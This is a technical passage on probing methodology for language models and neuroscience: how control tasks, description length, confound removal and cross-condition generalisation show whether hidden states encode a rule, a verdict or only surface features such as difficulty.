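With 1,000 prompts that describe the 200 coloured objects in five wordings each, encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If 20 examples are enough for a probe to give the correct colour-rule label a probability of 0.99 from then on, the first 20 labels take 20 bits and the other 980 take 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 34 bits. If each object's label comes from a coin toss instead, no probe can predict the label of an object it hasn't been trained on, so the code takes at least 200 bits on average. After training on all the prompts, both probes might label a sixth wording perfectly, so accuracy would not distinguish them.

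In Voita and Titov's experiments with ELMo's word-embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7. But the description length was much greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Of the ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the random tags a longer description length.

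They also tested a *variational code*, which includes the precision of the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. The two codes agreed closely. On the same layer, the pruned probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Description length partly provides the definition that Pimentel and colleagues wanted. If the model has computed the verdict, a probe should find it from a few examples. If the hidden state holds only the colour and the rule cue, an MLP has to learn to combine them, which takes more data and lengthens the code. The measure also remains informative when every test object is new. But it can't separate "red" from "accept" while only the colour rule is in force, because the two sets of labels are identical.

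### Untrained models and text-only baselines

Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on what the model has learned. The result depends heavily on which weights are random. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised everything above them. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent at the first layer, although the code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, including its embeddings, the MLP probe's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 47.9 per cent. The models and probes differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from the embeddings, because a trained word vector already encodes a good deal about part of speech.

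For the coloured objects, a probe for redness could do well on an untrained model, since random weights scramble the word "red" without erasing it. A probe for the verdict across two opposite rules needs the combination of cue and colour. Random nonlinear layers can make some combinations linearly readable, so this probe might also score above 50 per cent on an untrained model, and that baseline has to be measured too.

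Researchers can also compare a probe with one trained without context, or with a classifier that doesn't use the model at all. Pimentel and colleagues replaced each hidden state of BERT, a 2018 language model, with a fixed vector for the word. BERT's hidden states gave more information than the fixed vectors about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, in every language, but by at most 12 per cent. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on short character sequences from the text instead of the model's hidden states. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether test questions were in a model's training data, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two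 sets of questions.

A text-only classifier would detect "red" perfectly in the coloured-object descriptions, so a successful redness probe is unremarkable. This doesn't count against the model, which has to read the word to apply the rule.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues set out six standards for probing research: reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe, testing for causal relevance, showing trends across layers as well as the best score, separating claims about encoding from claims about causes, and checking stability across random seeds and data splits. They also advise comparisons with random representations. The advice is sensible, but they describe control tasks only as assigning random labels to inputs. A researcher who follows this description and tests the probe on wholly new items will get a chance-level score, which reveals nothing about the probe's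 capacity.

### Rule probes that cannot read the verdict

A probe can also succeed without memorising anything if another label predicts the one it is meant to learn. For example, a rule probe, which predicts whether the colour or the shape rule applies, may rely on a signal for the verdict. On red squares, the verdict is "accept" under the colour rule and "reject" under the shape rule, so the probe can score 100 per cent from that signal alone.

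One remedy is to train the rule probe only on prompts with the same verdict, but the probe can then often infer the rule from the object. Among accepted objects, every red square comes from the colour rule and every blue round object from the shape rule. The table gives the best score a rule probe could reach without any signal for the rule itself, assuming fifty objects of each type and a model that makes no mistakes.

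| Prompts in the data | From the verdict | From the object type | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Red squares only | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All accepted objects | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Red rounds and blue squares | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the *label-controlled* design. Red rounds get "accept" under both rules and blue squares get "reject" under both, so each object appears once under each rule with the same verdict. These items can't be used to separate verdict from colour, but they are well suited to training a rule probe because neither the object nor the verdict indicates the rule. Both prompts for an object must go in the same set, either training or test.

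The trained probe is then tested on the conflict items, red squares and blue rounds, where the verdict depends on the rule. It should still identify the rule on both types. Scoring them separately helps show whether the probe has accidentally learned some of the verdict as well. If it has, "accept" will push its output towards the same rule for both types, although "accept" goes with the colour rule for red squares and the shape rule for blue rounds. The push would therefore improve accuracy on one type and reduce it on the other.

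Ready-made data may not contain such perfectly matched items. If a model accepts 80 of 100 items under one rule and 20 of 100 under another, keeping 20 accepted and 20 rejected items from each rule stops the verdict from indicating the rule, but discards 120 of the 200 prompts. The items also have to be matched within each kind, or the probe can still combine verdict and content, as in the first row of the table. The matching should use the verdicts the model actually gave, since a mistaken "reject" on a red round can reveal the rule just as a correct one can.

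As with any rule probe, the test also needs cue wordings that weren't in the probe's training data. Differences in difficulty between the rules can also reveal which rule is in use.

### Rules in a new vocabulary

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tests rule probes on words that never occurred in their training data. The rules are six patterns of repetition: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another that shares no words with the first. Each prompt gives two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third.

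The study trains a linear probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary, tests it on the other, then swaps them and averages the scores. A probe that memorises a link between "cat" and ABBA can't use it on the vocabulary that contains "oil", so a control task on words is unnecessary here. The probe's input is the change that a layer makes to the hidden state, *h*(*l* + 1) − *h*(*l*), so the probe measures what the layer adds, not what it passes along.

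A second probe predicts the last visible word from the same changes. In Qwen3-8B, the rule probe did better in the middle layers, while the word became harder to recover over roughly the same range. The study reports the same broad pattern in four other models from three families. If everything had become easier to decode, both scores would have risen, so the opposite trends are more informative than the rule score alone. However, only the trends are comparable, because the word probe has different classes and is tested within a single vocabulary.

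Chance accuracy for six patterns is 17 per cent, but a probe could reach 50 per cent in either vocabulary without representing the whole rule. It would need only a signal for the repetitions among the three visible words, which narrow the six patterns to two. After "cat dog dog", for example, only ABBA and ABBB remain.

The last step, from 50 to 100, could come from the model's answer, since the model repeats the first word for ABBA and the second for ABBB. "Repeat the first word" is a verdict, but it transfers to new vocabulary as well as a rule does. Training only on patterns that end in A would hold that verdict fixed, but AABA, ABAA and ABBA all begin differently, so the visible words would identify the rule. No two rules in the set share both the visible words and the answer, as the colour and shape rules do for red rounds.

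## Removing differences in difficulty, wording and plausibility

The label-controlled design stops a rule probe from relying on the verdict, but one rule may still be harder to apply than the other. Suppose the descriptions state colour directly ("red") and shape indirectly ("has no corners"). The model will probably be less certain of its answers under the shape rule, so a probe that detects only uncertainty can distinguish the rules, even on inputs that are both red and round, which the model accepts under either rule.

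A probe could also tell the rules apart by their wording. If the shape rule takes twelve words to state and the colour rule three, the last token of the prompt comes later under the shape rule, and hidden states usually carry some information about position. A rule that contradicts ordinary usage, such as "call every round object a square", makes the correct answer improbable text, which a probe could also detect.

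### How much difficulty alone can predict

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that isn't of primary interest but correlates with the label and is encoded in the data. Language models encode difficulty. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can read the difficulty of competition mathematics problems from hidden states, in a form that several languages share. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a difficulty probe still worked after controls for prompt length and topic, and it predicted difficulty much better than the model's uncertainty about its first token did. Removing differences in that uncertainty therefore may not remove differences in difficulty.

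Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how high a score difficulty can produce. Earlier studies had trained probes to predict, from the first part of a model's written reasoning, whether its answer would be correct. Bulut reconstructed one of these probes on public data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.849 after only four tokens. When it had to rank successful attempts above failed attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496. On 192,000 outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a proxy for difficulty that ignored the reasoning altogether reached 0.873. The reason is visible in how the score breaks down:

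AUROC(pooled) = *λ* × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC(between problems)

Here *λ* is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With 100 problems that each have the same mix of successes and failures, *λ* is 0.01. Scoring perfectly within problems, rather than guessing, would then raise the pooled score by only 0.005. With one attempt per problem, *λ* is zero and the pooled score contains no within-problem comparisons.

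Difficulty doesn't always explain the whole signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, across questions, hidden states early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. Bulut found that only a small signal of this kind remained, concentrated in three problems.

In a crossed design, comparing the same object under both rules removes the object's own difficulty in much the same way. The comparison doesn't remove a difference in difficulty between the rules, because every pair contains that difference.

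### Effects that cancel in one average and not in another

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they decoded rules from brain scans. In a conventional group analysis, researchers calculate the difference in activity between two rules for each participant and then average the differences. If some participants find one rule harder and the rest find the other harder, the effects of difficulty have opposite signs and roughly cancel. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, pointed out that the effects don't cancel in this way in decoding studies, which usually average each participant's decoding accuracy, because accuracy rises above 50 per cent whichever rule produces more activity.

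Suppose a brain region responds only to effort, and its activity varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 unit. One participant finds the shape rule harder and another finds the colour rule harder:

| | Activity, colour rule | Activity, shape rule | Difference | Decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10 | 12 | +2 | 84% |
| Second participant | 12 | 10 | −2 | 84% |
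| Average | 11 | 11 | 0 | 84% |

The average accuracy suggests that the region represents the rule. Comparing the rules' difficulty across the group would show no difference, because neither rule is harder on average. A classifier trained on the first participant and tested on the second would be 16 per cent accurate, which would reveal the reversal, but decoding studies usually train a new classifier for each participant.

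Todd and colleagues then found the same pattern in their own scans, where the rules were flexible mappings from stimuli to responses. Standard decoding seemed to reveal the rules in the prefrontal cortex, while the conventional analysis showed no difference between them. Reaction times differed between the rules for individual participants but not for the group, and controlling for reaction times eliminated the decoding result. According to Discover Magazine's *fMRI*, Todd and colleagues objected only to the claim that such a region represents the rule, not to the claim that its activity can predict something.

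Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time from their own data and found that reaction time had a negligible influence on rule decoding with both. They accept that decoding gains sensitivity but loses specificity, so researchers have to think carefully about what else differs between their conditions. But they don't think this justifies returning to a less sensitive method.

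The two results are compatible, because reaction time can matter in one experiment and not in another. A later decoding study, *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, notes the conflicting findings and removes reaction-time effects for each participant, whether or not the group shows a difference. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* tests the confound directly. Its classifier separated blocks of trials about oneself from blocks about another person with 63.14 per cent accuracy, but the same analysis separated blocks with short and long reaction times with only 51.71 per cent accuracy, close to chance.

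Whether to correct for reaction time depends on why it differs between rules. If participants are slower under the shape rule because its cue is in smaller type, the delay has nothing to do with the rule, and correcting for it is right. If they are slower because checking a shape takes more steps, the delay is an effect of applying the rule, and the correction may also remove part of the rule signal. Todd and colleagues' result therefore means that difficulty could explain the decoding, but the region might still represent the rule. Because of this ambiguity, a signal that disappears after the correction is less informative than one that remains.

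### Averages over models, layers and seeds

Researchers who study language models often fit a separate probe to each model and average the accuracies, which can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the shape rule is harder for ten models and the colour rule is harder for ten others, so that average uncertainty across all twenty is the same under both rules. Each probe can still use the difference in uncertainty within its own model to identify the rule. Researchers therefore have to check each model separately, for instance by measuring how well answer uncertainty alone identifies the rule.

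Averaging probe scores over layers may not remove a confound such as a difference in the length of the rule cue. Every layer processes the same prompts, so the difference may be decodable throughout the model, and high scores at 32 layers are not 32 independent confirmations. Using random seeds that change only the probe's starting weights leaves the confound in place. Retraining the model with different seeds is more like testing new participants, since a different rule may be harder for each retrained model.

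Within one model, a researcher can train a probe on one set of descriptions and test it unchanged on another, which is difficult to do between brains. If shape is harder to judge in the first set and colour is harder in the second, a probe that relies only on difficulty will score below 50 per cent on the second set.

### Four remedies and what each assumes

| Remedy | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
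|---|---|---|
| Matching | Chooses prompts so that difficulty is the same under both rules | Comparable prompts exist, and the measure of difficulty is a good one |
| Regression | Predicts each number in the hidden state from difficulty and subtracts the prediction | Difficulty has a linear effect and overlaps only partly with the rule |
| Reversal in training | Trains the probe on prompts where the usually harder rule is the easier one | Such prompts exist and are otherwise typical |
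| Testing on disagreements | Trains as usual, then scores prompts where difficulty points to the wrong rule | The same, with enough such prompts for a reliable score |

For the last two, the researcher could describe colour as "the colour of a ripe tomato" and shape simply as "round". If the shape rule was harder in training, a probe that detects only difficulty will now predict the wrong rule nearly every time.

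Matching is the most transparent remedy, but matching by discarding cases can bias the results. Snoek and colleagues tried to predict sex from brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confound. Discarding people until brain size no longer correlated with sex did not lower accuracy as expected. Simulations showed that this selection inflates accuracy because it tends to remove the cases that are hardest to classify. Language model researchers can usually write new prompts instead of discarding old ones. They should also match more than the average difficulty. If the colour prompts are all of medium difficulty while the shape prompts are half very easy and half very hard, the averages are equal, but a flexible probe could still use difficulty to separate the rules.

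Matching sometimes requires adding a kind of item that the dataset lacks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data end. A probe for correct answers can succeed on these tests by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The study therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also counts a probe's score as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a classifier that uses the question's year, topic, length and keywords. For a rule probe, this comparison is useful only on cue wordings that neither the probe nor the classifier was trained on.

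Regressing a confound out of the hidden states keeps all the data, but it can push the probe's accuracy below chance. Snoek and colleagues traced this to fitting the regression on the whole dataset before splitting it, which can leave hidden-state values less correlated with the label than they would be by chance. If a value's correlation with the label is forced close to zero across the whole dataset, a positive correlation in the training portion has to be offset by a negative one in the test portion, so the probe learns the wrong sign. Fitting the regression on each training portion alone, then applying it unchanged to the matching test portion, removed the bias. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this procedure gives estimates closer to performance on new data, though results were mixed when the confound differed between datasets. Adding difficulty to the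 probe's inputs does not replace this correction, because the probe can then use difficulty to predict the label.

Regressing out a confound can't show whether a model represents a label when the confound and the label coincide. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart in Qwen3-14B. Each type came from its own dataset of 250 problems. The probe's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 33.5 per cent (chance is 33.3) after they regressed out the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that format explains the whole separation. But because each type had its own dataset, subtracting what the dataset predicts also removes any average difference between the types, so a linear probe was bound to fail even if the model did represent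 them. Using several datasets for each type would have made it possible to test whether it did.

### Grammatical sentences that are improbable

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used reversal in training to separate grammaticality from probability. Critics of earlier work argue that a model may seem to know grammar only because ungrammatical sentences are unlikely. A grammaticality probe could likewise be detecting probability, since all 25 models in the study (14 million to 14 billion parameters) assign higher probability on average to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical counterparts.

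The probe has very little room to memorise. Li and Kim take the last layer's hidden state at the final punctuation mark and subtract one class average from the other:

*θ* = *μ*(grammatical) − *μ*(ungrammatical)

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if *θ* · *x* is positive, where *x* is the sentence's centred hidden state. Li and Kim fit each probe to 1,600 sentences and by default repeat this 100 times with different samples.

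Their third experiment uses two collections of English sentences, BLiMP and SCaMP, divided into datasets for different grammatical contrasts, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each dataset they fitted three versions of the probe, drawing the training sentences only from the other datasets:

| Version | Grammatical training sentences | Ungrammatical training sentences |
|---|---|---|
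| Baseline | Any | Any |
| Favour | Most probable 20% | Least probable 20% |
| Counter | Least probable 20% | Most probable 20% |

If the probe detected only probability, the Counter version would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical. It should then score below chance on ordinary test sentences, where the grammatical ones tend to be more probable, although Li and Kim expected it to score at chance.

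Accuracy hardly changed. Compared with the baseline, the Counter version ranged from 3.19 points worse to 6.12 points better, depending on the model. The Favour version ranged from 2.61 points worse to 1.53 points better, so strengthening the usual correlation also helped little. Nearly every probe that clearly beat shuffled labels in the baseline still did so in the Counter version, except in the smallest models.

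These probes therefore do not mainly detect probability. Probability may still contribute in some models, because a loss of 3 points is large relative to the probes' margin above chance. In a later experiment on five of the strongest models, successful English probes averaged 66.6 per cent, only about 17 points above chance. The 6-point gain is harder to explain. Selecting sentences by probability also changes which constructions the probe trains on, and this might matter more than probability itself.

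Li and Kim tested plausibility separately, since a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. They fitted probes to plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, both grammatical and ungrammatical. A probe that detects general oddness should do badly on the implausible sentences, because all of them are odd. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 points on average.

They also applied a form of regression to the probe itself. Let *φ* be a direction fitted to another property, such as plausibility or truth. The corrected probe is

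*θ*′ = *θ* − (*θ* · *φ* / *φ* · *φ*) *φ*

which has no component along *φ*. This made almost no difference to accuracy. As a control, Li and Kim set *φ* to the average of 26 directions fitted to other grammatical contrasts, and the probes could no longer detect grammaticality. The control shows that the subtraction can remove a signal when *φ* contains it, which makes the first result much more convincing. Grammaticality and the other properties do overlap somewhat, since grammaticality probes succeeded in 11.2 per cent of tests on those properties, compared with 55.9 per cent of tests on grammar.

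### Repairing the robot probe

The task-progress probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues built for a robot failed a test on disagreements, because it barely reacted when the instruction named a different object. Adding altered instructions to its training data, all labelled as no progress, was not enough to repair it. The probe could fit a constant label by shifting its overall output, and its outputs for the two instructions stayed close together. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore paired each hidden state *z* with the hidden state *z*′ from the same moment under an altered instruction, and added a penalty:

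[*m*(*t*) + *φ*(*z*) − *φ*(*z*′)]₊²

Here *φ* is the probe's output, which is higher when more of the task remains, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The penalty is zero only if the output for the altered instruction is higher by at least *m*(*t*), a margin that grows from 0.5 at the start of the task to 2.5 at the end. The images are identical within each pair, so only the instruction can produce the gap. A second term kept the output tied to the progress labels.

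This training had almost no effect in the first five layers. The gap appeared around the sixth or seventh layer and levelled off at about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A delay is expected because the network first has to combine the text with the images. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the repaired probe's much lower R² to the imprecise "no progress" labels and to a weaker progress signal at the deeper layer.

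The robot's behaviour makes the first probe look less defective. In a fruit-picking task, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction but not the scene, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they swapped the positions of the target and another object, it grasped the target in only 3 of 18. Neither the first probe nor the robot was sensitive to the noun. The repaired probe responds to information about the instruction that, at least in this task, had little influence on what the robot did.

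## Measuring whether a rule is coded the same way for every item

A rule probe can pass all of these controls even if the model has no general signal for the rule. The model might mark the colour rule with one pattern of activity when it judges a red square and with an unrelated pattern when it judges a blue round object. A probe trained on both types of object can learn both patterns, and will then identify the rule perfectly on new objects of either type. To find out whether the model codes the rule the same way for both, a researcher has to train the probe on one type and test it on the other, or compare the two patterns directly.

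### Two measures of a shared code

*Cross-condition generalisation performance* (CCGP) is a probe's accuracy on combinations of variables that its training data left out. For a rule probe and *n* types of item,

CCGP = (1/*n*) Σ *A*(*i*), summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*

where *A*(*i*) is the accuracy on item *i*, under both rules, of a probe trained on the other items under both rules. Guessing gives 0.5.

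The *parallelism score* (PS) doesn't need a probe. For each item, take the average hidden state under each rule and scale the difference between them to length 1:

*v*ᵢ = [*h*(colour, *i*) − *h*(shape, *i*)] / ‖*h*(colour, *i*) − *h*(shape, *i*)‖

PS = average of *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ over all pairs of different items

Each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The score is 1 if switching the rule moves every item's hidden state in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are at right angles.

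Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined both measures for recordings from monkeys in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*. They did not assume which condition in one group matches which in the other. With eight conditions in two groups of four, they trained a classifier on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged over the 16 possible choices. For the parallelism score, they tried all 24 ways of pairing the groups' conditions and kept the highest average cosine.

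### Four points in two arrangements

Suppose a model judges a red square and a blue round object under both rules, which gives four hidden states. Here are two ways they could be arranged:

| Rule, item and correct verdict | Square | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, red square: accept | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Shape rule, red square: reject | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Colour rule, blue round: reject | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
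| Shape rule, blue round: accept | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the square, the first number codes the rule and the second codes the item. A rule probe trained on the red square puts its boundary halfway along the first axis. That boundary also works for the blue round object, so CCGP is 1. Changing from the shape rule to the colour rule moves both items by (−1, 0), so the parallelism score is also 1. But the verdict is the XOR of rule and item, so the two accepts are at opposite corners and a linear probe can't separate them from the rejects.

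In the orthogonal arrangement, the same change of rule moves the red square by (1, −1, 0, 0) and the blue round object by (0, 0, 1, −1). The dot product of these vectors is 0, so the parallelism score is also 0. A rule probe trained on the red square has weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and outputs 0 for both states of the blue round object, so its accuracy on that object is at chance. A probe trained on all four states can still learn any split, by giving a weight of +1 to the states on one side and −1 to the others. The weights are (1, −1, 1, −1) for the rule and (1, −1, −1, 1) for the verdict.

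| What the probe predicts | Square: accuracy | CCGP | PS | Orthogonal: accuracy | CCGP | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Item | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | 75% at best | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary rule probe scores 100 per cent in both arrangements, although the rule signal is the same for both items only in the square. Decoding accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model has a general code for the rule.

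The CCGP values depend on what the researcher holds out. Those in the table come from holding out one item under both rules (or, for the item probe, one rule with both items). If the training pair could also be the red square under the colour rule and the blue round object under the shape rule, the average for the square arrangement of points would fall to 0.75. Bernardi and colleagues point out that this is a peculiarity of having only four points, and that eight points on a cube give 1 for every choice of what to hold out.

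Real hidden states usually fall between the two arrangements. Suppose changing the rule moves each item's hidden state partly in a shared direction and partly in a direction of its own, with both parts equally long and at right angles. The parallelism score is then 0.5. If there is little noise, a probe trained to classify the rule on one item can still classify it correctly on the other, because of the shared part. The separate parts make the verdict decodable. So a model can have both a general rule code and a linearly readable verdict.

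Parallel directions don't guarantee generalisation either. If a single number codes the rule as 0 or 1 for the red square and as 3 or 4 for the blue round object, the directions are perfectly parallel. But a probe that learns a boundary of 0.5 from the red square will give 3 and 4 the same label. This is a good reason to report both measures.

Like any rule probe, both measures can also detect the wording of an explicit instruction. A stronger test would require the model to infer the rule without stating it in the prompt.

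### Unannounced reversals in monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues tested two monkeys using *reversal learning*. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four abstract images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. Each set of four correct responses is called a *context*, which here plays the role of the rule in force. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong, but then did better than chance on the other three the first time each appeared. A monkey that had learned four separate associations would have had to relearn each one, so these monkeys had inferred that all the responses had changed.

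Because the experiment uses only four images, each context is closer to a short list of answers than to a strict rule. The experiment can test whether the signal for the current list is the same for every image, but not whether the answers come from a general condition. Bernardi and colleagues also note that the monkeys had seen every experimental condition many times, and that a large table of trial sequences could produce the same behaviour.

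The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, CCGP for context was above chance in all three areas. After the image appeared, a classifier could still decode context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but CCGP there was at chance, as in the orthogonal arrangement.

Bernardi and colleagues found an even clearer contrast in an artificial network that they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear classifier could decode every one of them from the last hidden layer with close to 100 per cent accuracy. Only the two divisions that the network had trained on had a CCGP significantly above chance.

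When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by an average of 0.069 in the hippocampus and by 0.063 and 0.053 in the prefrontal areas. These falls were much less certain and not statistically significant, but in the prefrontal areas they were nearly as large as the falls in CCGP. The result connects the shared code with performance, but it is weak evidence that the shared code matters more than decodability.

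Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to people in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. Seventeen epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains pressed left or right for each of four pictures, and all the correct responses reversed every 15 to 32 trials. The 36 usable sessions, out of 42, provided 2,694 neurons, including 494 in the hippocampus. A session counted as showing inference if the patient did better than chance the first time a different picture appeared after the error that revealed a switch. In the other sessions, patients still learned the responses, but one picture at a time.

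When the analysis took two pictures at a time, a classifier could decode context from the hippocampus with 63 per cent accuracy in sessions without inference and 67 per cent in sessions with it, which is not a significant difference. CCGP and the parallelism score, which measure how far the code is shared between pictures, did differ significantly between the two kinds of session. In sessions without inference, both were almost always indistinguishable from chance.

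After the first session, the experimenters explained the structure of the task to every patient. Five patients began to infer only then, and their hippocampal activity began to show a context signal that generalised across conditions. Four others still did not infer, and they showed no such signal. The groups are small, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the signal merely reflected having heard the instructions.

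### How a shared code develops

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity in two macaques, starting with their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the combination determined whether they got a reward. They got one for blue followed by a square or green followed by a diamond, but not for the other two combinations. The researchers later added pink and khaki, which followed the same two shape–reward mappings as blue and green. "Context" here means which mapping the colour signals.

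While the monkeys learned the new colours, the accuracy of decoding context stayed about the same. But the accuracy of a classifier trained on one pair of colours and tested on the other rose from the first stage of learning to the last, when it reached that of ordinary decoding. The correlation between individual neurons' context preferences for the old and new colours also rose, from −0.15 in the first stage, which is not significantly different from zero, to 0.37 in the last.

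These measurements come from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming, so the context signal can't reflect a verdict. The signal for whether a combination predicted a reward, which is closer to a verdict, already generalised well to the new colours in the first stage. If a verdict signal can transfer to new items before a rule signal does, successful transfer of a verdict probe is weak evidence that the rule has a shared code.

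### Rule reversals in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) converts reversal learning into text. Each session uses four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". Every completed trial is a line with a word, its correct response ("left" or "right") and a reward of $25 or $5. The correct responses for all four words reverse every 15 to 32 trials, and the text doesn't mark the reversals. The model is given the lines so far and the next word, and its answer is the response to which it assigns the higher probability.

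Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. As in the patient study, a session counts as showing inference if the model does better than chance on the second word after a switch. About 16 per cent of sessions passed, and larger models passed more often. The threshold is fairly strict, since in a session with 12 switches the model must answer correctly on the second word after at least 10 of them.

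They measured how the models represented context just before the next word appeared, and again after the word, just before the response:

| Measure for context | Before the word: no inference | Inference | After the word: no inference | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

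Even in sessions without inference, a probe could decode the context from the hidden states with about 90 per cent accuracy before the word appeared. But in those sessions the model did not reliably use this information to reverse its other responses.

CCGP was almost as high, so it doesn't identify the sessions with inference either. The eight conditions combine context with the response and reward of the coming trial, but at that moment the model hasn't read the word that determines the response and reward. The held-out conditions therefore contain nothing new, and CCGP has to be close to ordinary accuracy.

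The 90 per cent may also overstate what the models had inferred. The preceding lines list the correct responses to recent words, so the text alone usually determines the context. Neighbouring trials also share nearly all their text, so a probe might learn to recognise particular blocks of trials. Holding out whole blocks would have tested this, but neither accuracy measure did so.

After the word appears, leaving out conditions does make a difference, but chance is no longer the right baseline for CCGP. A hidden state that carried only the current word would score 0.125 on average. If "baf" in the first context and "teq" in the second are left out of training, the probe is trained on "baf" only in the second context and "teq" only in the first, so it gets both wrong. The left-out words differ in 12 of the 16 choices. In the other four they are the same, and the probe performs at chance. Word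 identity was decodable with about 99 per cent accuracy, so it probably lowered the scores. When Zeng and Wang instead held out words under both contexts, CCGP was 0.754 without inference and 0.850 with it.

The rise in CCGP supports their view that a shared context code accompanies inference. However, in the main analysis, ordinary decoding accuracy after the word increased by 0.133, compared with 0.090 for CCGP, so the models don't show the clean separation found in the patients. Model size might also explain part of the difference, because the comparison pools sessions from all the models, and larger models both infer more often and have context that is easier to decode. Comparing sessions within each model would remove this confound.

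The difference was mostly in the last third of the layers, where decoding accuracy after the word was 0.701 without inference and 0.881 with it. Accuracy with and without inference was about 0.71 in the middle third and below 0.5 in the first third, possibly because the current word dominates the hidden state in those early layers. Context signals became clearer in later layers, while word identity was easy to decode throughout.

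### Training the geometry

Zeng and Wang also trained the models in two ways to test whether the shared code contributes to inference. The first was ordinary text prediction on new sessions with different invented words. The second, which involved no text prediction, compared the average hidden states for the eight conditions and penalised the model if the difference between contexts changed direction across combinations of response and reward. It applied the same penalty to the differences between responses and between rewards.

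| | Before training | Text prediction | Geometry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the second word after a switch | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Text prediction raised CCGP for context from 0.591 to 0.666 and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638. This shows that the shared code and inference can develop together, but not that one causes the other, because the training improves performance on the task directly.

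Geometry training is a better test because it targets the hidden states. Applying it only to the last third of the layers raised accuracy on the second word by 20.6 points, compared with 16.6 points for the middle third and 4.8 points for the first third, which was not significant. But the training groups hidden states by the true context and the correct response, so it might improve performance by giving the model information about the answers rather than by making the directions parallel. The weak effect in the early layers is some evidence against this, because that version used the same labels. A more direct control would use those labels to separate the conditions without making the differences parallel.

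### Combinations that models may represent by accident

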